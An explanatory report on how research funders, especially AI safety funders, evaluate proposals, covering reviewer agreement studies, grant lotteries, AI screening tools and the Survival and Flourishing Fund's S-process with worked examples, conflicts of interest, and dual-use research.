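Reviewers agree more in some programmes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of nearly 25,000 proposals to a European Union research programme, found high agreement between experts, usually three per proposal, even before they met to discuss their scores. The researchers thought strong proposals and fierce competition might partly explain this. They also warned that such studies are hard to compare because they involve different procedures and statistics.

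Reviewers agree more often on which proposals to reject than on which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers by checking whether each score passed a hypothetical funding threshold. The pairs agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications, but on only 33 to 35 per cent of those with the best scores. Chance explains part of the gap, because if few scores pass a threshold, two reviewers will agree that most applications fail it even if both are guessing.

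### Whether scores predict results

Two well-known studies of NIH grant review seem to contradict each other. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier and colleagues, 2018) reports on four mock panels in which 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 real applications for cancer research. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications.

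Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, compared panels' scores with the later output of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse produced about 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. The link remained after they allowed for the applicants' past records.

Both findings can be true. The 25 applications in the experiment had all eventually won funding, some after revision, so the sample excluded the hopeless proposals that reviewers most easily recognise. Pier and colleagues compared individual reviewers, while Li and Agha used final scores that combined several people's opinions. A sample of 25 applications can also be too small to show a weak link between scores and results that is clear in 130,000.

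Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed Li and Agha's data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 per cent. The NIH seldom funds applications outside that range. Within it, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have picked 58 per cent of those that ended up in the top half for citations, compared with 50 per cent if it had chosen at random. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations.

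On these figures, reviewers' judgement may be more useful than the paper's title suggests. Grants with scores ten percentile points better received about 96 more citations on average, and the median grant received about 128. But an individual grant's citations typically differed from the number predicted from its score by around 600. An agency that makes thousands of grants can benefit from a weak average effect like this, but a foundation that made 20 grants at each of two score levels, ten points apart, would probably not notice it. Chance alone would typically move the difference between the two averages by about 190 citations.

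Some of the effect may also reflect changes over time rather than good judgement. Over the decades, papers have attracted more citations and the NIH has become more selective, so later grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust the citation counts for the year of the award, although an earlier analysis had found that doing so didn't affect the link between scores and citations.

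### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder could choose among the good ones at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove proposals that fall below a standard. The funder may then fund a few outstanding ones directly, and it draws lots among the rest until the money runs out. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could identify the best 20 per cent of applications and then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

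The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder that is independent of the carmaker, introduced a partial lottery in 2017 for its Experiment! programme, which supported risky ideas. A jury chose its favourites, and the foundation drew further winners from the other proposals that the jury considered good enough. This made it possible to compare the two groups. The jury still had to read every proposal before the draw.

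The British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in 2022 of awarding research grants of up to £10,000 partly by lottery. Assessors decided only whether proposals met the standard, and the academy drew the winners at random from those that did. It reported early in the trial that more awards were going to researchers from minority ethnic backgrounds and to a wider range of institutions. The trial had no comparison group assessed under the old system, so changes in who applied could explain some of the increase. Neither trial has shown whether lottery winners do better or worse research than the people reviewers would have chosen.

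Choosing by lottery also discards whatever reviewers do know. Among NIH applications in the best 20 per cent, funding the better-scoring half instead of a random half would improve the average score by about five percentile points. Based on Fang and colleagues' figures, that would mean as many as 48 more citations per grant.

Before the draw, reviewers of technology-risk research would also have to remove projects that could cause harm. This is slow if the danger is in a technical detail, so a lottery would save less time than in a programme for historians.

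A lottery could still produce better evidence about the grants themselves. If the organisers of the grantmaking.ai round had drawn their 33 winners at random from the 91 endorsed proposals, they could have compared the winners with the other 58 a year later. Only chance would have separated the two groups at first. Some of the 58 would have found money elsewhere, which would make the comparison harder but also show how often unsuccessful proposals find other funding.

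### Reviewing in a small field

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of agreement among reviewers at an AI safety funder. The NIH and Norwegian figures come from programmes that have far more reviewers, cover established disciplines and use standard forms, so the exact figures may not apply here at all. But the main finding, that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, probably applies at least as strongly to research on events that haven't happened.

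Technology-risk funders often lack people who can judge a proposal. According to *Grantmaking*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, a programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy could consider only researchers nominated by trusted experts because it had limited capacity for evaluation. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs a grants programme for many causes, reported 654 applications and 42 grants in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Some good ideas went unfunded because nobody could study them in enough depth.

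Some reviewers also work with more than one funder. Zhang runs AISTOF and is one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. He also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt's AI safety programme. Ngo was a Manifund regrantor in 2025 and an evaluator for Lightcone Commons in 2026. A researcher who applies to four funders may therefore get fewer than four independent opinions.

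Reviewers can more easily judge an applicant they know, as funders can with their former students. But reviewers who have all heard the same praise may agree and still be wrong. High agreement in a small field could come from good information or from shared gossip, and you couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

Some disagreement among regrantors may be an advantage. If two people judged the same applications with a reliability of 0.25 each, near the middle of the Norwegian range, and each picked the best tenth, only about one in five of their picks would match. This would worry a donor who wants the single best list, but one who wants to try many unusual ideas might prefer regrantors who disagree, since an applicant whom most of them reject can still be funded by one. Bad projects can also get funded this way.

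A funder could measure agreement between reviewers with fairly little extra work. Foresight, for example, could send 40 proposals to two sets of advisers who don't see each other's comments. If each set had two advisers and each review took an hour, the second set would add 80 hours of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons already ask several evaluators to judge applications before computing grant amounts, so they may have much of the data.

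Li and Agha's study would be harder to repeat for research on technology risks, because citations are a poor measure of how much a project reduces risk. A confidential report that persuades one government to change how it checks missile warnings may do more good than a paper with a thousand citations.

### Using AI to screen applications

Funders with too few reviewers have begun to test whether language models can do some of the reading. Coefficient Giving's automatic filter for Project Tailwind only removes unsuitable submissions. Choosing the best proposals is harder, and the most detailed public test of whether models can do it comes from outside technology-risk research.

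Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial at a university programme that funds research on social problems. The programme receives more than 70 short applications a year, and academics, practitioners and staff choose about 15 for closer review. The team built a system of AI agents to make this first selection. Some agents reviewed the relevant literature and analysed each proposal from an academic's or a practitioner's point of view. Another compared proposals two at a time, chose the stronger one and gave reasons. The system combined more than a thousand of these comparisons into a full ranking, using the method used to rank chess players.

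The team tested the system on more than 200 applications from four years of past rounds. The AI identified the proposals that the programme eventually funded about as well as the first-stage human reviewers did, though its shortlist was slightly different. In the 2025–2026 round, it ranked all the applications in two days for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. Its reports also included points about borderline proposals that the human reviewers had missed, and helped staff find suitable experts for the next stage.

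This is encouraging evidence about cost, but weaker evidence about quality. The past funding decisions were human judgements, so a system that matched them perfectly would also have copied their mistakes. Some of the funded projects were years old when the test was run, and a model that searches the literature might have found their results or a grant announcement. The post doesn't mention any protection against this, and it gives no exact accuracy figures. Stanford Impact Labs still has people review every proposal, partly because it found early signs that the AI might change the results more for certain fields or methods.

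Wagh and Hanna, in *The Future of Grant-Making*, report a more modest result from several universities and MIT Solve, which supports social entrepreneurs. Their system used GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now far behind the best. It was most reliable at checking whether proposals met basic eligibility requirements and matched the funder's priorities. Inexperienced reviewers made more consistent decisions with its help, while experienced ones used it selectively. It did little to speed up individual reviews.

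Manifund has tried something similar for AI safety. Its tool, described in *Announcing Manival*, searches the web for evidence on criteria such as the team's expertise, scores each criterion, and uses a language model to combine the scores. Users can choose their own criteria or simulate the views of a grantmaker they respect. Manifund intended the tool mainly to flag promising projects for a person to examine.

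One early user tested Manival on an applicant he knew and was surprised by the low score. The tool had marked the project down for giving no information about the team's background, although the application contained plenty. A person checking the application would quickly notice this mistake, but a funder that automatically rejected applicants with low scores might never find it. If several funders used the same model this way, they could all reject an applicant because of the same mistake, whereas human reviewers who disagreed would give her another chance.

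## How the S-process turns several evaluators' judgements into grant amounts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its donors' money among its reviewers, called Recommenders, and lets each direct a share. The Recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each project, and a computer program turns their estimates into grant amounts. When reviewers disagree, many other funders average their scores or let one person decide.

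Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the S-process, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation, because participants use an app that simulates the grantmaking. Most of the money has come from Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype who is now one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, as Shapira explained in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026).

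### From estimates to grants

For each application, a Recommender draws a marginal value curve, which shows how much good she expects the next dollar to do at each level of funding. She chooses the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and how the curve bends in between. A two-person team's curve might start high and reach zero at $150,000, while a large institute's might start lower and reach zero at $2 million.

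The curve can never rise, which makes it hard to describe a project that is useless below some minimum amount of funding, such as a laboratory that can't open until it has bought one expensive machine. The first dollars do no good by themselves, but the Recommender can't value them less than the dollars that complete the purchase.

The Recommenders write notes on the applications, read each other's notes and discuss them in a series of meetings. The app shows where they disagree most, which helps them decide what to talk about. They can change their curves until the end of the last meeting.

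The donor, whom the fund calls the Funder, draws a similar curve for each Recommender. A high curve means the Funder trusts that Recommender's judgement. The curve falls as the Recommender directs more money, because Recommenders fund their best ideas first.

The program then spends a simulated budget in small steps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the Recommenders as taking turns to distribute money according to their curves. The fund explains all this in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let *v*(*i*, *j*, *t*) be the value that Recommender *i* places on the next dollar for project *j* when the project has already received *t* dollars from all the Recommenders together. Let *w*(*i*, *s*) be the value that the Funder places on letting Recommender *i* direct another dollar when she has already directed *s*. The program repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

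1. Find the Recommender with the highest *w*(*i*, *s*).
2. Give the next dollar to the project with the highest *v*(*i*, *j*, *t*) for that Recommender.
3. Add the dollar to the project's total and to the Recommender's total.

The result is a table of recommended grants. The Funder can still change the amounts, refuse a grant or make one that isn't in the table.

### A worked case

Suppose there are two Recommenders and three projects, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Recommender A values project X at 1 − *x*/200 and project Y at 0.6 − *y*/200, where *x* and *y* are the amounts the projects have received. Recommender B values only project Z, at 0.9 − *z*/200. No value can fall below zero. The Funder trusts A and B equally, so each directs 100.

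A gives the first 80 to X, because until then each additional dollar there is worth more than Y's starting value of 0.6. The next dollar is then worth the same to either project, so A splits the remaining 20 between them, leaving X with 90 and Y with 10. Another dollar for either would be worth 0.55. B gives all 100 to Z.

If the fund instead averaged the two sets of curves first and spent the whole 200 as a single budget, averaging would halve each project's curve, because each project has only one supporter. X would start at 0.5, Z at 0.45 and Y at 0.3. Spending each dollar where the averaged value is highest would give X 100, Y 20 and Z 80. Z would lose a fifth of its money because A sees no value in it.

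The loss can be much larger when a project's only supporter is heavily outnumbered. If five Recommenders shared A's opinions and one shared B's, each would direct about 33 of the same 200. The table compares the results, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| How the 200 is spent | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have separate budgets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| A and B's curves are averaged | 100 | 20 | 80 |
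| Five like A and one like B have separate budgets | 123 | 43 | 33 |
| The same six people's curves are averaged | 140 | 60 | 0 |

In the last row, Z gets nothing because its first dollar has an average value of only 0.15, while the last dollars for X and Y are still worth 0.25. One of the six people thinks Z should get everything she has, and with separate budgets she could give it 33 even if the other five disagreed.

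Averaging has an advantage if everyone uses the same scale. In the two-person case, averaged grants are worth about 1 per cent more than separate budgets by A's and B's combined estimates, because some of Z's money would do slightly more good at X and Y. But two evaluators who agree may still give different numbers, such as 0.9 and 0.45. If B halved all his numbers, averaging would cut Z's grant from 80 to 30, while separate budgets would still give it 100. An evaluator could therefore gain influence under simple averaging by exaggerating.

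The Funder's curves set the size of the separate budgets. Suppose the Funder valued A's recommendations at 1 − *a*/200 and B's at 0.9 − *b*/200, where *a* and *b* are the amounts each has directed. A would then direct 110 and B 90, so X would receive 95, Y 15 and Z 90.

### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

In 2025 the fund combined the two approaches by using a simulated Recommender alongside the human ones. Its curves were the average of the human Recommenders' curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) calls it the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

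If the Funder in the worked case divided the 200 equally among A, B and the mean, each share would be about 67. Z would get 67 from B's share and 13 from the mean's, for a total of 80, the same as with averaging alone. In the six-person case, the mean would count as a seventh participant, with a share of 29. None of that share would go to Z, but B's ally would still give Z 29, only a little less than before. Including the mean therefore shifts money towards projects that many people like, but it can't remove a lone supporter's share.

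The 2025 grants show both patterns. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, received a recommendation of $919,000, including $676,000 through the Synthetic Mean. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, received a recommendation of $1.61 million. None of it came through the Synthetic Mean, and one group of three Recommenders accounted for $1.56 million.

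Once some Recommenders have given a project most of what it needs, every Recommender values the next dollar less, and the others usually spend their money elsewhere. They might have paid for much of the same grant if the early supporters hadn't, so these figures shouldn't be read as votes.

### Speculation Grants

An application usually needs a Speculation Grant before the Recommenders see it. The fund's single application form also counts as a request for this grant, which any one of its roughly 40 Speculators can approve. If a Speculator approves it no later than two weeks after the round's deadline, the application is guaranteed a place in the round. Recommenders can add an application that has no Speculation Grant, but they rarely do.

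The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95 per cent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Applications without one seldom reach the evaluation stage, so the share of all applicants who receive one could be much lower.

A Speculation Grant also gets money to organisations sooner. Most receive it within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. The fund later subtracts the early grant from the amount the Recommenders choose. The Secure AI Project kept the $520,000 it had received from Speculators, even though the 2025 Recommenders later settled on $383,000. Across that round, early grants exceeded the later recommendations by $590,000 in total, which is a small cost for distributing several million dollars months sooner.

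Speculators' budgets are repaid when a round settles their grants, which gives them some reason to back projects that the Recommenders will like. They don't know who the Recommenders will be, so they can't tailor their choices closely. The Speculators' combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million, according to Manifund, so more applicants can now reach the Recommenders. This may be one reason the Recommenders have so much to read.

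The fund can't support an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor. By default, grantees must publish their work under open licences, with exceptions for things that secrecy protects, such as the design of tamper-detecting hardware.

### Tracks for freedom and fairness

Since 2024 the fund has divided its Recommenders into three tracks. In 2025 and 2026 the Main Track had six Recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. Freedom Recommenders look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere. Fairness Recommenders look for ways AI could help people who have little power.

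The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) gives a political reason for the split. Often only the left or the right champions a value that would benefit everyone, and a panel seeking bipartisan agreement may then neglect it. The fund wanted reviewers who strongly believed in each value to have money to direct. This extends the argument for separate individual budgets to groups.

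Applicants can flag a proposal for either or both of the two themed tracks, but Recommenders in all three tracks can fund any eligible application. In 2025 they funded work outside their own track so often that the fund called the distinction less meaningful. The Freedom Recommenders directed $13.99 million that year. Applications flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million from all the Recommenders together, and those flagged for both values received another $10.71 million. Even if the Freedom Recommenders had funded all of these grants, more than $2 million of their money would still have gone to applications not flagged for freedom.

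### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund began offering part of its money as matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it raises money from other donors. Each organisation chose its own deadline and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. An organisation with a $100,000 pledge at a rate of 2 would get $2 for every $1 it raised, so it would need to raise $50,000 to claim the full amount.

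Organisations that accepted a matching pledge got a boost in the algorithm, which counted the good that the outside money would do. The matching rate was the number of pledged dollars an organisation could claim for each outside dollar it raised. A lower rate should increase the boost because it requires more outside money, but it also makes the pledge harder to claim. FAR.AI chose a rate of 0.25 for a pledge of $719,000 and would have had to raise nearly $2.9 million to claim it in full. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3 and needed to raise only $90,000 to claim $270,000.

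For example, Palisade Research, which studies the dangers of advanced AI systems, received $205,000 early from Speculators. The Recommenders settled on a total of $1,133,000. The remaining $928,000 was a matching pledge at a rate of 1, and Palisade had until 31 March 2026 to raise an equal amount elsewhere.

The 2025 list contains 29 matching pledges worth $8.83 million, about a quarter of the recommended total. The organisations would have needed to raise about $15.4 million from other donors to claim the full amount. The fund hoped the pledges would encourage new donors and make grantees less dependent on Tallinn. But donors would probably have given some of the $15.4 million anyway, in which case counting its full benefit in the algorithm would make matched projects look better than they are. The fund could test this by asking new donors what they had planned to give, without telling them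 that their answer affected the match.

The process can help other donors even without a pledge. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more money for some organisations than Tallinn had provided. This takes little extra work because the Recommenders' curves already show where they think the next dollars should go.

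### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

Both rounds paid out far more than the fund had estimated. The table shows the amounts in millions of dollars, grouped by the track of the Recommenders who directed the money.

| Recommenders | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
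| Synthetic Mean | No estimate | 3.58 | No estimate | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has often given more than it estimated. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024, of which none fell below the estimated range and at least seven exceeded it. The 2025 Fairness Track was a rare case of a total below the range. Someone who decided not to apply because a track was expected to give only $2 million to $4 million would usually have underestimated the money available.

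The two Funders in the 2026 Main Round, which included all three tracks, were Tallinn, who provided $34.10 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, who provided $29.03 million. Tallinn's amount was almost the same as the total for 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute had both been Funders in the second half of 2023, although Manifund calls the 2026 round the fund's first with more than one Funder.

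The fund recommended 115 grants in the round, up from 88 in 2025, and the average rose from about $390,000 to $549,000. It announced the results on 30 September, just over five months after applications closed. It originally recommended $64.58 million in total, but cut that by about $1.4 million within two weeks, after a dispute over the process and the public withdrawal of one recommendation. It warned that more details might change. It expected to pay out $63.64 million, including Speculation Grants that exceeded the later recommendations.

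Most surprisingly, the Freedom Track's three Recommenders directed an average of $10.4 million each, compared with $2.7 million in the Fairness Track and $2.2 million in the Main Track. The fund had given the Main Track the largest estimated budget because it covered the widest range of values. The published budgets evidently don't limit the Funders, whose opinions of individual Recommenders can matter much more.

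Three smaller rounds in 2026 covered climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Each had its own Recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million. The fund planned to announce the results by the end of November but had published none by 1 November.

### Projects with one enthusiastic supporter

A Recommender with a large budget who misjudges a project can fund it despite everyone else's doubts. The fund accepts this risk deliberately. It says the process is meant to favour projects that at least one Recommender is "excited to fund", and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

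Recommenders can publicly dissociate themselves from a grant, and they did so for two of the 88 grants in 2025. At least two recommenders dissociated themselves from the $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. About five-sixths of that money came from the Main Track and the rest from the Synthetic Mean. The objectors could refuse to fund the company and warn readers, but they couldn't block the recommendation. Similarly, in the worked case, someone who thought Z was harmful could only value it at zero, the same as someone who had no interest in it.

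A process that follows the most enthusiastic evaluator will also tend to overrate projects, especially those that are hard to judge. Suppose twelve people estimate the value of the same project, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. The highest estimate will, on average, be about 1.6 standard deviations too high.

Discussion should reduce this error, because an enthusiast who learns that eleven colleagues disagree has a reason to lower her curve. The Funder can also give less money to an evaluator whose enthusiasm seems unreliable. The best argument for the process is that a few unusual projects may do most of the good. If so, missing one is worse than funding several failures. A panel that needs broad agreement would fund fewer failures but might also reject the unusual projects.

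This argument is plausible for early research, where a failed grant does little harm beyond wasting money, but weaker for a project that could cause serious harm. The fund also does not seem to have published a comparison of how its grants turned out. In 2025, 30 of its 88 recommendations came from a single track with nothing from the Synthetic Mean. In a few years, the fund could check whether those projects had more failures, or more great successes, than the rest.

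### How much depends on who is chosen

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that its Recommenders change from round to round and may have different opinions, so a project that failed once might succeed later. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names three Recommenders from the Main Track, none of whom was named in 2025. The three named from the other tracks all returned. Some Recommenders stay anonymous, so the full turnover is unclear.

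Changing the panel makes blind spots less likely to last for years and gives an applicant whom one group misunderstood a new hearing. But a charity that relies on the fund for salaries can lose a large part of its budget because a supporter left the panel, even if its work hasn't changed.

The fund could find out which grants depended on one Recommender without running another round. It could remove one Recommender from the simulation, divide that person's share among the others and recalculate the grants, then repeat this for each of the twelve. The dependence would probably be lower than the published track figures suggest, since the remaining Recommenders could spend more on a project that had lost its main supporter.

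### Nine minutes per application

The fund expects a Recommender to spend about 30 hours on a round. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has served four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after the Speculators had filtered them. Thirty hours divided evenly among 200 applications is nine minutes each, with no time left for meetings.

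The fund requires only that Recommenders skim each application that has a Speculation Grant, so they can spend longer on the ones that interest them. Mowshowitz still felt short of time, even though he already knew many of the applicants and always spent more time than expected, sometimes several times as much. The procedures made him return to every application several times, often with little benefit, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the load.

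Twelve Recommenders working the expected 30 hours each would spend 360 hours on a round, which works out to about $175,000 in grants per hour in 2026. If they worked three times as long, the figure would still be about $58,000. Coefficient's busy technical team handled about $21,000 in grants per hour in 2025. The comparison leaves out the Speculators' work, and Coefficient's grantmakers do more than read applications, but it gives some idea of the time pressure on Recommenders.

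With so little time, evaluators have to rely on what they already know. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, wrote that he couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications and had to use rules of thumb. Nine minutes can be enough to judge a familiar organisation, because the Recommender may have followed its work for years, but an unknown researcher in another country has only the application. All twelve Recommenders might skim it without any of them studying it, although any one of them could have funded it.

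Mowshowitz remains positive about the process overall. He says AI tools helped in 2026 and that better software could save much more time. He also found so many good projects that he would have directed far more money to them. If most applications near the cut-off are good, choosing the wrong one matters less. But evaluators who can't investigate properly are less able to tell whether the applications are as good as they look.

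### Playing the system

Recommenders can sometimes get more of what they want by hiding their opinions. Suppose B valued X as much as A does. If both were honest, X would get 100, Y 20 and Z 80, with A paying 80 of X's 100 and B paying 20. If A pretended to value X less and gave it only 40, B would raise its own contribution to 40, and A would have 60 left for Y. The totals would then be X 80, Y 60 and Z 60. By A's real values, this is worth about 6 per cent more than the honest result, but B does worse.

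Mowshowitz says people can game the S-process a little, but not without being obvious. Recommenders explain their ratings to each other, so someone who praised an applicant in her notes but gave it a low curve would have to explain why. He also says the fund shuts out people who try to game the process. These checks work best in a small group whose members know each other well. It is not yet known whether they would work on a larger platform with many donors.

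### What Lightcone Commons changed

Habryka, chief executive of the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched such a platform in July 2026. He had worked on Lightspeed Grants, an earlier attempt at a faster process. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* promised applicants a decision within 60 days, with a faster route for urgent cases. Tallinn asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund to include the programme's $9.62 million in its announcement for the second half of 2023.

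In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) describes a version of the S-process that many donors can use at once. The table compares this version with the original.

| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | One or two in recent rounds | Anyone fairly likely to give at least $50,000 in a round |
| Rounds | One main round a year since 2024 | Every three months at launch, with monthly rounds planned |
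| Evaluators' reading | At least a skim of every guaranteed application | Whatever each evaluator chooses |
| Independent researchers | Must arrange a fiscal sponsor | Can apply directly |
| Quick grants | Speculators | Direct grantors, whom donors invite |

Donors on Lightcone Commons can fund projects directly, rely on evaluators (including ones they bring themselves), or do both. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for a donor who needs to decide which evaluators to trust, and 50 for one who wants to choose projects directly. A donor who brings a trusted evaluator might need only two or three hours.

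When several donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor is giving away $3 million and wants a project to have $100,000, while another is giving away $1 million and wants it to have $150,000. They pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the first $100,000, respectively, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. This makes donors much less tempted to wait for someone else to pay, although a donor could still hide her interest in a project, as A did.

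At the end of a round, everyone has to approve their final grants, but no donor or evaluator can veto another's grant. If one donor changes her budget, the others can change theirs in response. Donors then have two months to pay, and Habryka says he will permanently exclude anyone who doesn't.

Applicants answer four questions, about their work, their plans for the money, the people involved, and practical details. They can edit their answers after submitting them. Evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know well, as Mowshowitz planned to do. This addresses the nine-minute problem, but an application on an unfashionable subject may now go unread, whereas the original process guarantees that it is at least skimmed.

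A direct grantor can pay a project immediately and recover the money if donors later fund the same project. If she gives $10,000 in September and donors allocate $50,000 to the project in October, the first $10,000 of their allocation goes back into her budget and the project gets the other $40,000. If donors allocate nothing, her budget shrinks. Like a Speculator, she has a reason to predict what others will support.

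The platform normally charges donors 5 per cent on top of their grants. It keeps 3 per cent for software, checks and payments, and pays evaluators 2 per cent of the money that donors direct through them. On $45 million of grants, the evaluators' fees would total $900,000 before any discounts, an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 people on the platform's November list. That should pay for more careful work than evaluators can do in 30 rushed hours. But the fee also rewards evaluators for attracting money, and donors may prefer evaluators who share their opinions over those who would change their minds.

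Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. By 1 November the platform's estimate was about $45 million. The platform had planned to announce its recommendations around 23 October but still had not published a list of grants or a final total. Some applicants had apparently heard privately, since the prediction-market site Manifold Markets announced on 1 November that donors had decided to give it $275,000.

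The second round is due to close in mid-December. Habryka hopes monthly rounds will eventually cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks, from the months applicants wait in the original process. Evaluators would then have to read year-round, and the platform would need enough of them to replace those who tire of it.

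## Conflicts of interest, harmful research and withdrawn grants

A proposal that most reviewers support can still fail other checks. The reviewer who liked it most may be the applicant's former colleague, or the results might help an attacker as much as a defender. Some funders also have a conflict of interest, because their money comes from the companies that the research examines.

### Declared conflicts and recusal

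A reviewer has a conflict of interest when she, or someone close to her, could gain or lose from a funding decision. She may work at the applicant's institution, own shares in the applicant's company or live with someone who works at either. Conflict rules usually require her to declare the connection and, if it is serious, to take no part in the decision (recusal). At the NIH, a reviewer with a conflict leaves the room while the panel discusses the application.

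Disclosing a conflict of interest warns readers, but people who have the conflict can still influence the decision unless they recuse themselves. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers and shared a house with its executive director, who was engaged to one researcher's sister. Readers could be more sceptical of the grant, but they couldn't tell whether a funder without those ties would have made it.

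Recusal is easier on a large panel. If one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve Recommenders steps aside, the other eleven can still fund the applicant. At a one-person fund such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, nobody else can take over the decision. A small funder can reject the proposal instead, and Astral Codex Ten gave "complicated conflicts of interest" as one reason it turned people down in 2025. Rejection avoids favouritism, but the applicant loses a grant because of whom she knows.

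Separate budgets can also help with conflicts of interest. Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Track Recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received a funding recommendation in the same round. Nearly all of the recommended money came from a three-person track on which neither served. Recusal would produce this pattern, although the other Recommenders would still have known they were judging their colleagues' employer.

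Readers can make this check only because both men agreed to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept three of its twelve Recommenders anonymous that year, and two in 2026. Anonymity protects evaluators from lobbying and angry applicants, but then only the fund can check the evaluators' connections.

Funders publish more about whom they will fund than about how they handle reviewers' connections to applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its eligibility rules, the Future of Life Institute publishes a rule against violence, and the Astralis Foundation and Coefficient Giving have stated positions on financial ties to AI companies. None of these policies covers a reviewer who used to work with the applicant. AI safety funders seem to rarely publish detailed rules on this.

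### Legal and reputational checks

Legal checks establish whether a funder may pay an applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) can recommend grants to charities in most countries, but not in those the United States has declared foreign adversaries. It normally recommends funding for companies only if they are in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. To satisfy US charity law, a company elsewhere would probably have to accept further conditions, such as a stricter promise to make its work open source.

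These checks can delay even urgent grants. A charity usually receives a Speculation Grant within about 20 business days of approval, but checks by the donor-advised fund that holds the money can add one to three months. For a company, background checks alone can take one to three months.

A reputational check covers what applicants have said and done in public, and whether a grant to them would embarrass the funder or its other grantees. This standard is much vaguer than a list of eligible countries, and it can discourage a host charity from making unusual grants. According to Manifund, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy.

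A funder that makes these checks only after offering support can be publicly linked to an applicant it goes on to reject. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute sent a letter of intent for $100,000 to a foundation connected with a Swedish online newspaper that critics described as far-right. The institute said that later checks showed the foundation did not share its values, and it rejected the proposal without paying anything. A Swedish magazine then reported on the letter, linking the two organisations in public before the institute explained the rejection in a statement on 18 January 2023.

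Checking every applicant's background at the start would waste a lot of time. At one hour each, checking the nearly 300 applicants in the institute's 2015 competition would have taken almost 300 hours, compared with 37 for the winners alone. Checking the likely winners after the ranking, but before sending any letters, would have taken little time and avoided the problem.

The Future of Life Institute's current page for applicants, *Grantmaking work*, rules out funding anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment, and requires grantees to work peacefully and lawfully. The institute also refuses unsolicited requests, which should leave it with fewer unfamiliar applicants to check. The page doesn't present either rule as a response to the 2023 case, and neither would prevent the institute from sending another letter too early.

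### Findings that could help someone cause harm

Some safety research has to study dangerous abilities directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund paid SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. A developer needs to know which tasks its model completed so that it can fix the weakness, but an attacker could use the same list to decide which model to try and what to ask it.

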